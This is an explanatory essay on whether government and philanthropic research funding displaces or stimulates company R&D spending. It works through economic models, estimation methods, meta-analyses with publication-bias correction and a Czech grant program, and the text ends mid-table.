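# Does Public and Philanthropic Research Funding Displace or Stimulate Company Research?

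## What crowding in and crowding out mean and how each can happen

Governments, foundations and charities fund research in many areas where companies also fund it, such as new drugs, weapons and clean energy. A more recent example is alignment research, or research on how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and how to detect when they do not. Companies may respond to this outside money by cutting their own research spending, raising it or leaving it unchanged. Economists call the cut "crowding out" and the rise "crowding in".

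The distinction matters because public research money is usually meant to make up for a shortfall in company research. A company cannot keep all the benefit of what it discovers, since other firms learn from it, so companies left to themselves do less research than would be worthwhile for society. Public money that merely replaces company money does little to fix that. The economists Blank and Stigler studied the question in 1957, and by the end of the 1990s there were more than 50 papers on it, many of which contradicted one another, according to David and Hall's *Heart of Darkness* (2000). David and Hall thought this was partly because economists had measured the effect without working out how it might happen.

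### Terms and units

Private research means research and development that companies pay for with their own money, whoever performs it. It includes a drug company's payment to a university laboratory, but not work that the company's own staff do on a government contract. Outside funding means research money from governments, foundations or charities. Crowding out is full when private research falls by a dollar for every extra dollar of outside funding, and partial when it falls by less.

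In studies that evaluate subsidies, additionality means an increase in a company's own research spending that a subsidy causes. Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022), in *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, describe a range of possible results. A subsidy can replace company money, leave company spending unchanged, or induce the company to spend more, and only the last is additionality. Aristei, Sterlacchini and Venturini found that subsidized manufacturing firms in the largest EU countries between 2007 and 2009 did not replace their own money with public grants, but did not add any either.

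The multiplier, m, is the change in private research spending, in dollars, per extra dollar of outside funding. A value of −1 means full crowding out, 0 means no response, and anything above 0 means crowding in. Each extra outside dollar raises total research spending by 1 + m dollars, which is 60 cents if m is −0.4 and $1.30 if m is 0.3.

Many studies report an elasticity instead, which is the percentage change in private research for a one percent change in outside funding. The conversion is:

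m = elasticity × (private research ÷ outside funding)

Suppose companies spend $800 million a year in some field, outside funders spend $200 million, and the elasticity is 0.1. If outside funding rises 1 percent, or $2 million, companies raise their spending 0.1 percent, or $0.8 million. So m, the company spending added per extra dollar of outside funding, is 0.8 ÷ 2, or 0.4. Multiplying the elasticity by the ratio of company to outside spending gives the same result, 0.1 × 4.

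The value of m depends heavily on the ratio of company spending to outside funding. If the outside funders spent $800 million and the companies $200 million, the same elasticity would give an m of only 0.025. In the original field, full crowding out corresponds to an elasticity of −0.25, not −1. A very small elasticity can also mean a noticeable amount of money. Dimos and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.015 and public support equal to about a fifth of company research spending to calculate 7.5 cents of extra company money per public dollar.

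### Who receives the money

"Public research funding" covers at least three policies, and there is no reason to expect one multiplier for all of them.

A government can fund company research through grants or cheap loans for projects that the company hopes to profit from. Tax credits also support company research, but the company picks the project and collects the money after it has spent its own. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, point out that companies free to choose tend to use tax credits for projects that pay off soon, whereas an agency awarding grants can try to pick projects that would benefit society more than the company.

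A government can also buy research, as when an agency that wants a better radar hires a company to develop it. Under the U.S. Code (2021), an agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. It uses a grant, under *31 USC 6304*, when it mainly wants to support or stimulate some public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. For companies, a research contract is often a sign that a large purchase order may follow. David and colleagues therefore expect contracts to affect company spending more strongly than grants do, and the effect to be harder to isolate.

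The money can also go to universities and nonprofits. Companies then receive nothing directly, so they can respond only to what the researchers discover, whom they train, or how much they now cost to hire.

Studies in this literature use the word "grant" in different senses, which causes confusion. David and Hall use it for exploratory research, most of it at universities, and use "contract" for any work that serves an agency's mission, even if it is done inside a government laboratory. In the studies that Dimos and colleagues collect, grants go to firms.

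### How a company's spending changes

David and colleagues start from a simple model in which a company ranks its possible research projects by expected return and funds them in order until the next one would earn less than the money costs. Money from past profits costs less than money from lenders or new shareholders, so each additional dollar tends to cost more as the research budget grows. In this model, outside funding can alter private research only by changing the projects' expected returns or the cost of money.

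A company might have five possible projects that cost $10 million each, with expected returns of 25, 20, 15, 11 and 8 percent. If raising money costs the company 10 percent, it funds the first four projects and spends $40 million.

Now an agency gives the company $10 million for the 20 percent project, which it was going to do anyway. The company spends $30 million of its own money instead of $40 million. It does not put the savings into the 8 percent project, because that project still earns less than the money costs. This is duplication, and m is −1. If the agency had paid for the 8 percent project instead, the company would still have spent $40 million, and m would have been 0. So much depends on whether the agency can find projects that companies would have skipped. David and colleagues doubt that it always will, because an agency under pressure to show successes has a reason to back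 projects that look likely to succeed, which companies would most readily pay for themselves. Something similar happens with contracts, because firms often do research at their own expense to help them win government orders, and a government that pays for that research relieves them of the cost.

The result changes if the company is short of finance. Suppose it can raise only $20 million on any terms, so it does the 25 and 20 percent projects and leaves two good ones undone. A $10 million grant for the 20 percent project now frees $10 million for the 15 percent project, and total research rises by the full amount of the grant. The company's own spending stays at $20 million, so m is 0. Relieving the shortage has prevented crowding out but has not produced crowding in. (If the company can raise more money, but at a steadily rising cost, there is partial crowding out.) For m to rise above 0,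 the grant must have some further effect, such as making investors see the company as less risky. If the award lowered the cost of money from 10 percent to 7, a company with ready access to finance would take on the 8 percent project with its own money.

Outside funding can also pay for things that outlast the project. A company that has built a test facility and assembled a specialized team with public money can run its next project more cheaply. The lower cost raises the expected return, so some projects that were not worth funding before become worthwhile.

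Funding may also affect research at companies that don't receive it. A firm that sees a rival win a government contract may expect the rival to bring the resulting technology to the commercial market first. It may also expect the agency to share the results with other firms, since an agency that buys equipment benefits from having more suppliers. Either expectation makes the firm's own project in that area less valuable, so the firm may drop it. A study that looked only at the contractor would miss this effect.

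Knowledge is the least predictable channel. Research results from a university or a public laboratory can lead a company to do more research by making its next step cheaper or more likely to work. David and Hall add that firms need their own researchers to use what others discover, so the prospect of useful public results may lead them to start exploratory projects early. But the same prospect can lead a company to cut its own long-term work and wait for the public laboratory's results. If competitors will be able to use those results too, the company may stay out of the area altogether. The effect depends on whether the public result replaces work the company was about to do or opens up work it could not have done before, and theory does not settle which is more common.

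A large public program in a technology may also encourage companies to do their own research by leading them to expect subsidies for the technology's users or government help in bringing it to market. David and Hall give solar power and methanol fuel in the 1970s as cases where public research stimulated company research.

Training works more slowly because scientists take years to train, so a bigger public budget today gives companies more researchers to hire some time from now. The adjustment is rarely smooth. David and Hall describe programs such as Apollo as pushing salaries in the relevant fields up too far and then back down. When the public budget shrinks, companies hire the people who trained during the boom. Private research then grows as public research falls, which can make it look as if public spending had been crowding out private research, even though the public program produced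 the extra researchers. Universities with ample public money may also turn out graduates who want to be professors and are less immediately useful on company projects.

### One hundred specialists

The remaining channel is the cost of hiring researchers, which is central to David and Hall's model. Most of a research budget goes on pay. If the number of qualified people cannot grow quickly, a funder who wants more research has to hire them away from other employers.

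Suppose a field has 100 specialists, all working at companies and earning $200,000. If an outside funder hires 10 of them, the companies are left with 90, and pay rises because the funder and the companies are competing for the same people. How much it rises depends on how badly the companies want to keep their specialists. The invented figures below show a small rise and a large one.

| | Before | Pay rises 5% | Pay rises 15% |
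|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists at companies | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Specialists with the outside funder | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pay per specialist | $200,000 | $210,000 | $230,000 |
| Company spending | $20.0 million | $18.9 million | $20.7 million |
| Outside spending | $0 | $2.1 million | $2.3 million |
| Multiplier in dollars | – | −0.52 | +0.30 |

In both cases the companies do a tenth less research. But in the right-hand column they spend more than before, so an economist with only the spending figures would report crowding in. Total research has not risen, since there are still 100 specialists at work. The outside funder may have changed what 10 of them work on, which could be very valuable.

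David and Hall's general result follows the same pattern. When the supply of researchers is fixed, more public money always reduces the number working at companies and raises researchers' pay. Company spending rises if a one percent drop in the number of company researchers raises pay by more than one percent, and falls if it raises pay by less. If pay did not change, each extra public dollar would displace a dollar of company spending.

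They then assume that some public researchers produce general knowledge that makes company researchers more productive. Companies still end up with fewer researchers in the short run, but each researcher is worth more to them, so their research spending is more likely to rise. It also follows that moving a fixed public budget toward basic research increases both the number of company researchers and spending on them, because companies benefit from the knowledge without facing more competition for staff.

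Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that American government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly. David and Hall use those estimates to calculate that, in the short run, company spending should rise with public spending only where the government's share of research is below about 22 percent. The American share was around 60 percent in the late 1960s and 36 percent in the mid-1990s, so David and Hall's model implies crowding out for that whole period, weakening as the share fell. Many of the American studies found the opposite, as David and Hall acknowledge. They call their calculations conjectural, and the mismatch is a good reason to use the model to understand how the effects work, not to predict their size.

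Over a longer period higher pay draws in new people, from universities and from abroad, and the number of researchers at companies can rise along with public funding. The bar is fairly high. On David and Hall's rough figures, where the government employs a fifth of all researchers, a lasting one percent rise in pay would have to bring in more than 1.8 percent more researchers. David and colleagues list four conditions that favor crowding in across a whole economy:

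- the public sector employs a small share of researchers;
- the supply of researchers responds strongly to pay;
- public money leans toward grants over contracts;
- the return on company research falls off only gradually as companies do more of it.

One grant to one company will not change scientists' wages, so wage effects matter mainly when a funder is large relative to the pool of people it hires from. That pool may be small. David and Hall note that their assumption of fixed supply fits a narrow technical specialty better than a whole industry, at least for the first few years, because people who know one technique are harder to find than chemists in general.

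### Whether crowding out is always bad

David and Hall ask whether crowding out is a failure, as nearly everyone who studies it assumes. They say economists had not raised this question in the literature before.

Companies may sometimes do too much research, although the usual view assumes that they do too little and that losing any of it is a loss. When several firms race for a patent that only one can win, each has reason to spend heavily to finish a few months before the others, but society gains only by getting the invention a few months sooner. Firms may also pursue the same approach and neglect others, or fund research that mainly takes customers from a competitor. David and Hall suspect something similar in information technology, where companies develop rival basic designs in the hope of owning the standard, and buyers delay purchases until they see who wins. In such cases, the project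 a company abandons when public money arrives may have been worth little to anyone else, and the researchers it releases could do more good elsewhere.

David and Hall are not persuaded that this happens on a large scale. Economists have described these races in theory far more fully than they have documented them. The limited evidence at the time suggested that one firm's research does not, on the whole, lower the returns of others in its industry, plausibly because competitors learn from each other's work even as they compete. David and Hall also cite simulations by Jones and Williams, who found overinvestment in the economy as a whole quite unlikely except under conditions such as very high interest rates.

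Even if an area is overfunded, a government that wanted to use its own research to push companies out of only that area would need to know which areas have too much research and which too little, with a precision that David and Hall say nobody has. It would also have to do the work at least as well as the companies it displaced. David and Hall would rather change companies' incentives by reducing the reward for coming first, making tax credits less generous for each additional dollar of research, or weakening the copyright and patent protection of a dominant standard. They make a partial exception for public research that aims to reach a discovery first so that no company can gain exclusive rights to it, and they mention that the US National Institutes of Health tried something similar in the 1990s when a company sought patents on gene fragments. They conclude that crowding out need not be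 bad, but that harmless cases do not by themselves make public research a good way to cause it, so it still matters whether public money displaces company money or adds to it.

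## How studies estimate the effect of research funding on company spending

To estimate the multiplier, an economist needs to know what companies would have spent if outside funding had been different. Nobody can observe that, so every study infers it from other companies, other fields or other years. The simplest approach is to check whether companies spend more in the areas where outside funders spend more. They often do, but this is weak evidence of cause, because the same things attract both kinds of funder.

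### Why a plain correlation misleads

When a technique such as gene splicing or fiber optics becomes practical, agencies and companies both put money into it. Similarly, a company known for its radar work tends to win radar contracts and also to spend its own money on radar. David and colleagues treat this as a central problem in the literature. Economists use the term "selection bias" for the resulting error in estimates of the funding's effect.

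In the invented example below, companies cut their research spending by 50 cents for every dollar of outside funding, so m is −0.5 in all four areas. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Research area | Company spending if there were no outside funding | Outside funding | Actual company spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 80 | 30 | 65 |
| D | 110 | 40 | 90 |

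An economist can see only the last two columns. From each area to the next, outside funding rises by $10 million and company spending by $25 million, which suggests an m of 2.5. The true effect is negative, but the more promising areas get so much more of both kinds of money that the two rise together. Data on a thousand areas that funders had chosen in the same way would produce the same wrong estimate, with more apparent precision.

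The bias can also make outside funding appear to crowd out company spending. If an agency deliberately funds areas that companies neglect, company spending will be low where outside funding is high, even if companies would have spent just as little without the agency.

The main research designs are different ways of estimating the missing column.

### Fixed effects and matching

A fixed-effects study compares each firm or area with itself over time, so its permanent advantages don't distort the estimate. Suppose outside funding for area B rises from $20 million to $30 million and company spending falls from $40 million to $35 million. Dividing the change in company spending by the change in outside funding gives −0.5, the true effect. Most such studies also include year effects, which remove the influence of changes shared by all firms or areas in a given year, such as a recession.

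This works only if the area did not become more or less promising as its funding changed. Suppose a breakthrough in area B raises what companies would have spent on their own from $50 million to $70 million, and the agency adds its $10 million because of the same breakthrough. Company spending rises from $40 million to $55 million, and the estimate is +1.5. David and colleagues expect simple fixed effects to fall short because opportunities change at different speeds in different fields. Timing can also distort the estimate because, as the economist Frank Lichtenberg pointed out, a firm that does research to qualify for a contract may raise its spending before the award arrives.

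Lichtenberg's 1984 study of American firms, which David and colleagues review, shows how much the choice of comparison can affect the result. Firms with more government research money mostly also spent more of their own, relative to sales. But the relationship turned negative when Lichtenberg used changes within each firm between 1967, 1972 and 1977. David and colleagues caution that errors in the funding data can lower estimates based on changes. Purely random errors, though, usually shrink an estimate toward zero without changing its sign, so they would not explain the reversal by themselves.

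Matching compares a funded firm with an unfunded one that resembles it on measures such as size, industry and past research spending. It assumes that, among firms that look alike on these measures, funding is more or less random. This fails if a firm applied because it had just had a good idea, which no dataset records. The firm would have raised its spending anyway, so the comparison overstates the grant's effect. A related method estimates each firm's probability of taking part in a program and uses it to correct the comparison. Isabel Busom did this for Spanish firms with subsidized research loans, but the data showed only which firms had support and not how much, so Busom could not calculate an effect per dollar.

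### Regression discontinuity

Some programs rank their applicants and fund them in order down to a cutoff. If an agency funds the top 10 of 30 applicants, numbers 10 and 11 are probably about equally good, but only number 10 gets the money. A regression discontinuity study compares applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it. The economist Sabrina Howell, who has used the method to study American small-business grants, explains it in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary. The main requirement is that officials set the cutoff independently of the ranking. If they stretch the budget to include a favorite who came eleventh, the two groups are no longer alike.

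Often few applicants fall close to the funding cutoff, so economists include others further away, such as those ranked 5th and 15th, and adjust for rank. The wider the range, the more the estimate depends on that adjustment. The estimate also applies mainly to borderline applicants. The strongest applicants may have had other ways to pay for their projects, in which case grants to them would displace more company money than the study suggests.

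### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is something that changes research funding but has no other connection to company research. Economists estimate the effect of funding using only the part of it that varies with this variable. Data can confirm that the variable changes funding, but the case that it has no other connection to company research rests mostly on argument.

Scott Wallsten's study of small-business awards used the total budget of the awards each firm could have competed for as an instrument. No single firm controls that budget, but the instrument would fail if agencies set larger budgets in fields where companies were already planning to do more research. Lichtenberg's 1988 study used the government contracts potentially available for the products a firm makes. With this instrument, the relationship between government contracts and company research changed from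 positive to negative. But more government buying also raises expected sales, which give firms another reason to do research, so Lichtenberg included government sales as a separate factor.

**National budgets and fixed shares.** Some studies construct an instrument by dividing changes in a national budget among industries according to fixed shares. If aerospace has historically received 40 percent of defense research money and chemicals 5 percent, a $1 billion increase predicts $400 million more for aerospace and $50 million more for chemicals. Economists then check whether company research grew more in aerospace than in chemicals. Because the shares are fixed, an industry's newest opportunities cannot affect its predicted funding. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) applies this method to defense research funding for industries in several rich countries.

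*A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2025) distinguishes two ways to justify such a design. One requires many budget changes that are unrelated to the industries' prospects, and the other requires the shares to be unrelated to those prospects. One country's defense budget provides few independent changes, and a single military buildup can dominate the result. If the international tension behind a buildup also brought large orders for aircraft, aerospace firms would have had a second reason to do more research, and the estimated effect of research funding would include the research prompted by those orders.

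**Windfalls from administrative rules.** Economists can also use funding cutoffs to compare whole fields. Suppose an agency funds applications in order of rank until its money runs out, and those near the cutoff have about an even chance of success. A field with six applications near the cutoff should expect three to succeed. If five succeed, at $2 million each, the field gets a windfall of $4 million. Economists can then compare what companies later do in lucky and unlucky fields. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison using American medical research grants.

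This design assumes that the lucky fields did not have better borderline applications. One check is whether a field's windfall in one year predicts its funding in the next. If the windfall was luck, it should not. Azoulay and colleagues also point out that windfalls are unexpected. An increase that scientists knew about in advance might draw more of them into the field, and this design would not measure that effect.

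In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined the budgets of the five agencies that provide about 90 percent of American federal research money. They found 257 large changes between 1947 and 2019 and read budget documents, congressional reports, speeches and newspapers to learn the reason for each one. They excluded 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra health research money in the 2009 stimulus. The rest mostly had longer-term aims, such as landing on the moon. They dated each change to the quarter when it took legal effect, because the spending can come years later, when companies already expect it. They then estimated how far the economy departed over the next 15 years from the path predicted from its recent history.

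Reading the records can identify reactions to a recession, but it cannot rule out that Congress was responding to a slower trend, or to a new technology that would have raised productivity without public money. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to address this by controlling for past productivity and for the share prices of technology, manufacturing and health companies, since investors may spot a promising technology early. The estimates also depend heavily on a few large events. Leaving out the space agency NASA gives a similar productivity effect for nondefense research, but a much less certain one.

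### What these comparisons miss

A study that compares winners with losers gives no information about firms that never applied, and it can mislead if the award affects the losers. Suppose a $1 million grant leads the winner to spend an extra $200,000 of its own money on research, while the loser expects the winner to reach the market first and cuts its research by $300,000. The gap between the two firms' spending widens by $500,000, so the study would estimate m at 0.5. But their combined spending falls by $100,000, so the true m is −0.1.

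Year effects also remove any rise in researchers' pay caused by a large public program, because the rise affects every firm at once. A study may correctly estimate how a grant changed one firm's research relative to another's, but miss that all of them could afford fewer researchers. Studies of whole economies count the higher pay as extra research spending.

This may partly explain why results differ by level. In David and colleagues' tally of 33 studies, 9 of the 19 that looked at firms or parts of firms reported that public money replaced company money on balance. Only 2 of the 14 studies of industries or whole countries did. Higher pay would produce this pattern, but so would new opportunities that attract both kinds of money to the same industries, or real benefits that spread from one firm to another. The tally cannot separate these explanations.

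Many studies also stop too early. Azoulay and colleagues find that only about 20 percent of the grants the US National Institutes of Health awarded between 1980 and 1985 had led within ten years to research that a patent cited. Fieldhouse and Mertens find almost no change in productivity for several years after an increase in nondefense research funding, and clear gains only after 8 to 15 years.

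Their results for defense show that the sign of the effect can also change. They measure research capital, the stock of past research spending minus depreciation. About five years after an increase in defense research funding, private research capital was up by as much as 85 cents for each dollar added to defense research capital at its peak. Later it was down by as much as 88 cents. A study that covered only the first five years would have found strong crowding in.

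Following a whole economy for 15 years reveals little about any particular program. Studies of single programs, on the other hand, may produce results that don't represent public research funding in general, as the economist Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*.

### What studies measure

The multiplier counts company research dollars, so only a study of company research spending can estimate it directly. But total spending doesn't show whether the kind of research changed. Albert Link found that American firms with more federal research money in 1977 spent more of their own money on research overall, but less on basic research.

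Spending data are also hard to get. Wallsten had employment data for 481 firms but research spending data for only 81, because the spending data covered only publicly traded companies. Large companies publish their total research spending, but they rarely disclose how they divide it among technologies while that information still has commercial value. This makes it hard to measure crowding out in one narrow field, and it helps explain why so many studies measure something else.

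Studies often use patents to measure the effect on companies. A company patent that cites publicly funded research suggests that the research was useful, but the company might have paid for the same work itself. Azoulay and colleagues therefore also count patents in the same area that do not cite the public research, to test whether total company patenting rose. They acknowledge that patenting can rise even if company investment falls. Companies may get more patents from a smaller budget by hiring people who trained on public grants or by using public results to choose better projects.

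Howell's work on small firms measures venture capital, revenue and survival as well as patents. Venture capital is closer to what the multiplier measures, because it shows whether private investors put in money after a grant. But a startup may spend that money on sales staff, and the investors might otherwise have put it into another startup. Venture capital data also leave out established companies that pay for research out of profits.

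Productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital, is a less direct measure of company research spending, because it can rise when companies use public discoveries without changing what they spend on research. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that productivity eventually rises by about 0.2 percent when nondefense funding raises the government's research capital by 1 percent, which implies a very high return on the public money. Yet private research capital rises by at most 20 cents per federal dollar. Some of the productivity gain probably came through state and local governments, which built more schools, roads and water systems after the funding increases.

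## Government grants to companies: results across many studies

Economists have reviewed the research on company grants repeatedly since 2000. The early reviews mostly counted how many studies found that grants displaced companies' own research spending and how many found that grants increased it. Later reviews estimate the average effect on that spending, which is slightly above zero. A subsidy dollar adds about a dollar to total research, with companies increasing their own spending by only a few cents. But some firms respond to a grant by spending much more of their own money, and others by spending less.

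### Counting the results

In the tally by David and colleagues, studies using American data were more likely to find that public money replaced private research. Among studies of firms or parts of firms, 7 of the 12 American ones found replacement, compared with 2 of the 7 from other countries. David and colleagues suggested that American research contracts and the newer European grant programs might work differently.

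The reviewers declined to calculate an average. Their main complaint was that economists seldom specified which change in policy they were studying and what response would count as crowding out. Giving one firm a grant while its rivals get nothing is a different policy change from enlarging a whole national program. The estimates ranged from full displacement, in Wallsten's study of American small-business awards, to a dollar of extra private research per public dollar, in Robson's study of national spending, and an average of the two would not describe either result.

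García-Quevedo's *Do Public Subsidies Complement Business R&D?* (2004) combined results from studies of firms, industries and countries. Of its 74 results, 38 showed additionality, 17 showed crowding out and 19 showed no clear effect, according to Ugur and Trushin's *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* (2022). Crowding out again looked more common in American data and in studies of firms, but García-Quevedo could not confirm either pattern after allowing for other differences between the studies.

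Two later reviews, both summarized in *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026), were somewhat more favorable to subsidies. Zúñiga-Vicente and colleagues (2014) found that about 60 percent of studies supported crowding in. Becker (2015) found that older studies usually reported crowding out, while newer ones tended to report that subsidies stimulate private research.

A count of studies gives a study of 50 firms the same weight as a study of 50,000. It also groups precise estimates of zero with estimates too noisy to be informative. And it makes no adjustment for unpublished results, so it can be misleading if researchers publish some kinds of result more readily than others.

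### Correcting for publication bias

Researchers and journals tend to prefer statistically significant results, which chance alone would rarely produce. Small studies give noisy estimates, so only their large estimates will be significant. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) explains that if researchers don't publish the others, the published estimates are an unrepresentative sample of all the research. Their average will then be too high, or too low if researchers mostly leave out positive results.

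Meta-regression is a way to estimate this bias and remove it. Each data point in the regression is an estimate from an earlier study. Dimos and colleagues begin by putting all the estimates on one scale, because some studies measure the effect of a subsidy in money, some in percentages, and some only compare firms that had a subsidy with firms that did not. They need two numbers from each study. One is the t-statistic, t, which is the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain it is). The other is the degrees of freedom, df, which is roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the study estimated from them. From these they calculate a partial correlation, r:

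r = t ÷ √(t² + df)

The result lies between −1 and 1. It shows how closely subsidies and private research move together after allowing for the other factors in the study. Its own standard error is:

SE = √((1 − r²) ÷ df)

Suppose a study reports a t-statistic of 2.4 with 400 degrees of freedom. Then r is 2.4 ÷ √(5.76 + 400), or 0.119, and its standard error is 0.050. The table adds two more invented studies, one smaller and one larger.

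| | t | df | Partial correlation (r) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small study | 2.1 | 100 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Medium study | 2.4 | 400 | 0.119 | 0.050 |
| Large study | 4.8 | 10,000 | 0.048 | 0.010 |

All three are statistically significant, and their simple average is 0.124. But the less precise the study, the larger its estimate, which is the pattern that publication bias would produce. The next step is to fit a line through the three points:

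r = intercept + slope × SE

Here the intercept is about 0.03 and the slope about 1.8. The slope measures publication bias. Without selective publication, small studies would scatter evenly on both sides of the true effect, and the slope would be close to zero. The intercept is the corrected effect, because it is the value the line predicts for a study with a standard error of zero, which would not need a lucky estimate to reach significance. For the medium study, the line implies that about 0.03 of the reported 0.119 is due to the subsidy and 0.09 (1.8 × 0.050) to publication bias. The simple average overstated the effect about fourfold.

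Dimos and colleagues refine this by giving precise estimates more weight and by reducing the weight of each estimate from a study that reports many, so that no single study dominates. They also allow for differences in country, type of firm and research method, since small studies might find larger effects for a genuine reason, such as covering better programs.

### The average after correction

Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, applied this kind of correction to 52 firm-level studies published since 2000. They rejected crowding out but found no evidence of substantial additionality.

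In 2022 Dimos, Pugh and three other economists returned to the question with a narrower set of 25 studies that all measured companies' research spending net of the subsidy. Of the 347 estimates in these studies, 29, or 8.4 percent, show a statistically significant fall in private research spending. About 60 percent of the remaining estimates show an increase, and about 40 percent show no clear effect. The 8.4 percent is not the share of programs that displace private money, because one study can supply dozens of estimates and a small study can easily miss modest displacement.

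After correction for publication bias, the partial correlation is between 0.025 and 0.051, depending on the statistical model. Dimos and colleagues follow a guideline under which anything below 0.07 is small. Publication bias is modest on average partly because it changed direction. The slope that measures it is about −1 in studies published before 2008, so the less precise studies leaned toward crowding out. In later studies it is between 1.5 and 2, so the less precise ones leaned toward additionality. Dimos and colleagues conjecture that crowding out was novel at first, and that researchers later looked for novelty in the opposite finding. The change in bias could explain part of the shift that Becker noticed, but probably not all of it, because in three of the four models subsidies had larger effects in data that began in 1996 or later, even after allowing for that change.

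Partial correlations can't be read as amounts of money, so the estimate of 7.5 cents of extra private research per public dollar comes from a much smaller group of six subsidy studies that reported elasticities. The estimate also depends on a modeling choice. Dimos and colleagues let both the effect and the publication bias change over time, which gives an elasticity of about 0.015. If they hold both constant, the elasticity is 0.003, and the same conversion gives 1.5 cents. They have good reason to prefer the first version, which fits the data much better. But with only six studies behind it, the 7.5-cent estimate is best read as a little above zero.

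Correcting for publication bias does not remove selection bias in the original studies, which can distort a large, precise study as much as a small one. The 25 studies show signs of selection bias. Those that did not try to correct for it reported larger effects in three of the four models. Those that compared changes over time in funded and unfunded firms reported smaller effects in all four models, and those that used instrumental variables did so in two. Many of the remaining studies used matching, which removes only part of the bias. The true average could therefore be lower than the corrected one.

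Fornaro's August 2026 review is more optimistic. It covers about 20 years of research on subsidies and tax credits and concludes that both lead companies to spend more of their own money on research. But the review summarizes the studies in words without correcting their estimates, and Fornaro acknowledges that publication bias may have affected the conclusion.

### Why some firms respond more than others

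Dimos and colleagues also compare types of firm in their meta-regression. In two of the four models, they find weaker subsidy effects in studies restricted to high-technology firms, and in two they find stronger effects in studies restricted to manufacturers. For small and medium-sized firms, they find a weaker effect in one model and no clear difference in the other three.

Ugur and Trushin offer an explanation for such differences, which is that an agency knows less than the firm about how productive the firm's research is. A firm that is very good at research already does nearly as much as it finds profitable, so a subsidy can do little to change its plans. But it is also likely to submit a strong application, and the agency, which cannot tell how much the firm would have done without help, may fund research that would have happened anyway. Ugur and Trushin expect this to be most common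 among large, old and research-intensive firms. It might also help explain the weaker results for high-technology firms, many of which are research-intensive.

The second part of their explanation is that firms that dislike risk discount uncertain returns more heavily, so the same subsidy does less to make an uncertain project attractive. This would weaken firms' response to subsidies for basic research and during economic crises.

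They tested these predictions on 43,650 British firms between 1998 and 2012. For each comparison, they weighted the unsubsidized firms to closely resemble the subsidized group on measured characteristics. Small firms, young firms and firms that did relatively little research for their industry increased their research when subsidized. Large, old and research-intensive firms, which received over 85 percent of the money, did not. The response was also smaller or undetectable for basic research and in crisis years. The usual case for public support is strong in both situations, because other firms are likely to benefit from basic research and private finance is scarce in a crisis.

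The two groups may still differ in unmeasured ways after weighting. Other studies disagree about basic research, where Ugur and Trushin cite two that found more additionality and one that found crowding out.

The evidence on firm size is also mixed. In Blank and Stigler's original study, the largest American companies, those with more than 5,000 employees, were the ones in which public contracts and private research went together. But that study covered contracts and compared firms at a single point in time. The weak result in the meta-regression may also be poor evidence about size. Only about 15 percent of the subsidy estimates come from samples restricted to small and medium-sized firms, and the comparison group includes mixed samples that contain many such firms. The meta-regression also compares studies of different programs in different countries. A better test would compare small and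 large firms in the same program and use a funding cutoff to deal with selection.

### A Czech program with a funding cutoff

In *Crowding in or crowding out?*, Bajgar and Srholec (2025) made that comparison for the ALFA program, which paid Czech companies and their research partners about €340 million between 2011 and 2018. Three or four evaluators gave each proposal a score out of 100, and the agency funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. In the part of the program that Bajgar and Srholec studied, the agency funded fewer than one in four proposals.

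Their working version, *Are Subsidies to Business R&D Effective?* (2023), compares firms whose proposals scored within five points of the cutoff, using official surveys of research spending. They say no earlier study of subsidies with a comparable design had data on firms' research spending. They dropped one of the four funding rounds because the scores jumped suspiciously at the cutoff, which could mean that someone had raised the scores of favored proposals. In the other rounds, they tested whether firms just above and just below the cutoff differed before the awards. Four of the 38 tests were significant at the 10 percent level, about as many as chance would produce.

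In firms with up to 250 employees, total research spending was about 60 percent higher during the project than it would have been without the subsidy, and private research spending also rose. Both remained higher in the three years after the project. In larger firms, private research spending fell by more than a quarter during the project, with no clear effect afterward.

These percentages are better evidence of direction than of size. An award to a large firm paid out roughly 1 million Czech crowns a year, while the median large recipient spent 26.7 million on research. If that firm cut its own research by a quarter, the cut would be several times the grant money it received. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 4 percent to about 46 percent, and a 4 percent fall would be close to one-for-one displacement. Bajgar and Srholec advise caution about the results for large firms.

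The published version reports the same contrast. In small and medium-sized firms, each unit of subsidy was associated with about 2.3 units of additional research spending. That figure probably includes the subsidy itself, since the main measure was total spending, in which case m is about 1.3. Later grants to these firms from the same agency may also explain part of the lasting rise. Bajgar and Srholec found that sales increased in the short term, but they found no effect on patents, employment or productivity.

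They give three reasons to expect a difference between small and large firms:

- small firms have more trouble raising money for research;
- a large firm has many projects under way and can more easily submit one that it would have done anyway;
- an award improves a small firm's reputation with investors more than a large firm's.

In the published version they find that access to finance played an important part.

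The program's rules may have mattered too. ALFA paid at most 45 to 80 percent of a project's cost for small firms and 25 to 65 percent for large ones, so every recipient had to contribute its own money. Suppose a project costs 10 million crowns and the subsidy covers 45 percent. If the firm would not otherwise have done the project, its own spending rises by 5.5 million for 4.5 million of subsidy, and m is about 1.2. If it would have done the project anyway, its own spending falls by 4.5 million, and m is −1. A cost-sharing rule can therefore produce strong crowding in without changing investors' opinions, if the agency funds projects that would not otherwise have gone ahead.

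### How a small average can combine opposite effects

The Czech result for smaller firms is many times larger than the 7.5 cents in the meta-regression, but the two can be consistent. The hypothetical program below gives a quarter of its money to small firms that respond strongly and the rest to large firms that cut their own research a little.

| | Small firms | Large firms | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
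| Subsidies | $25 million | $75 million | $100 million |
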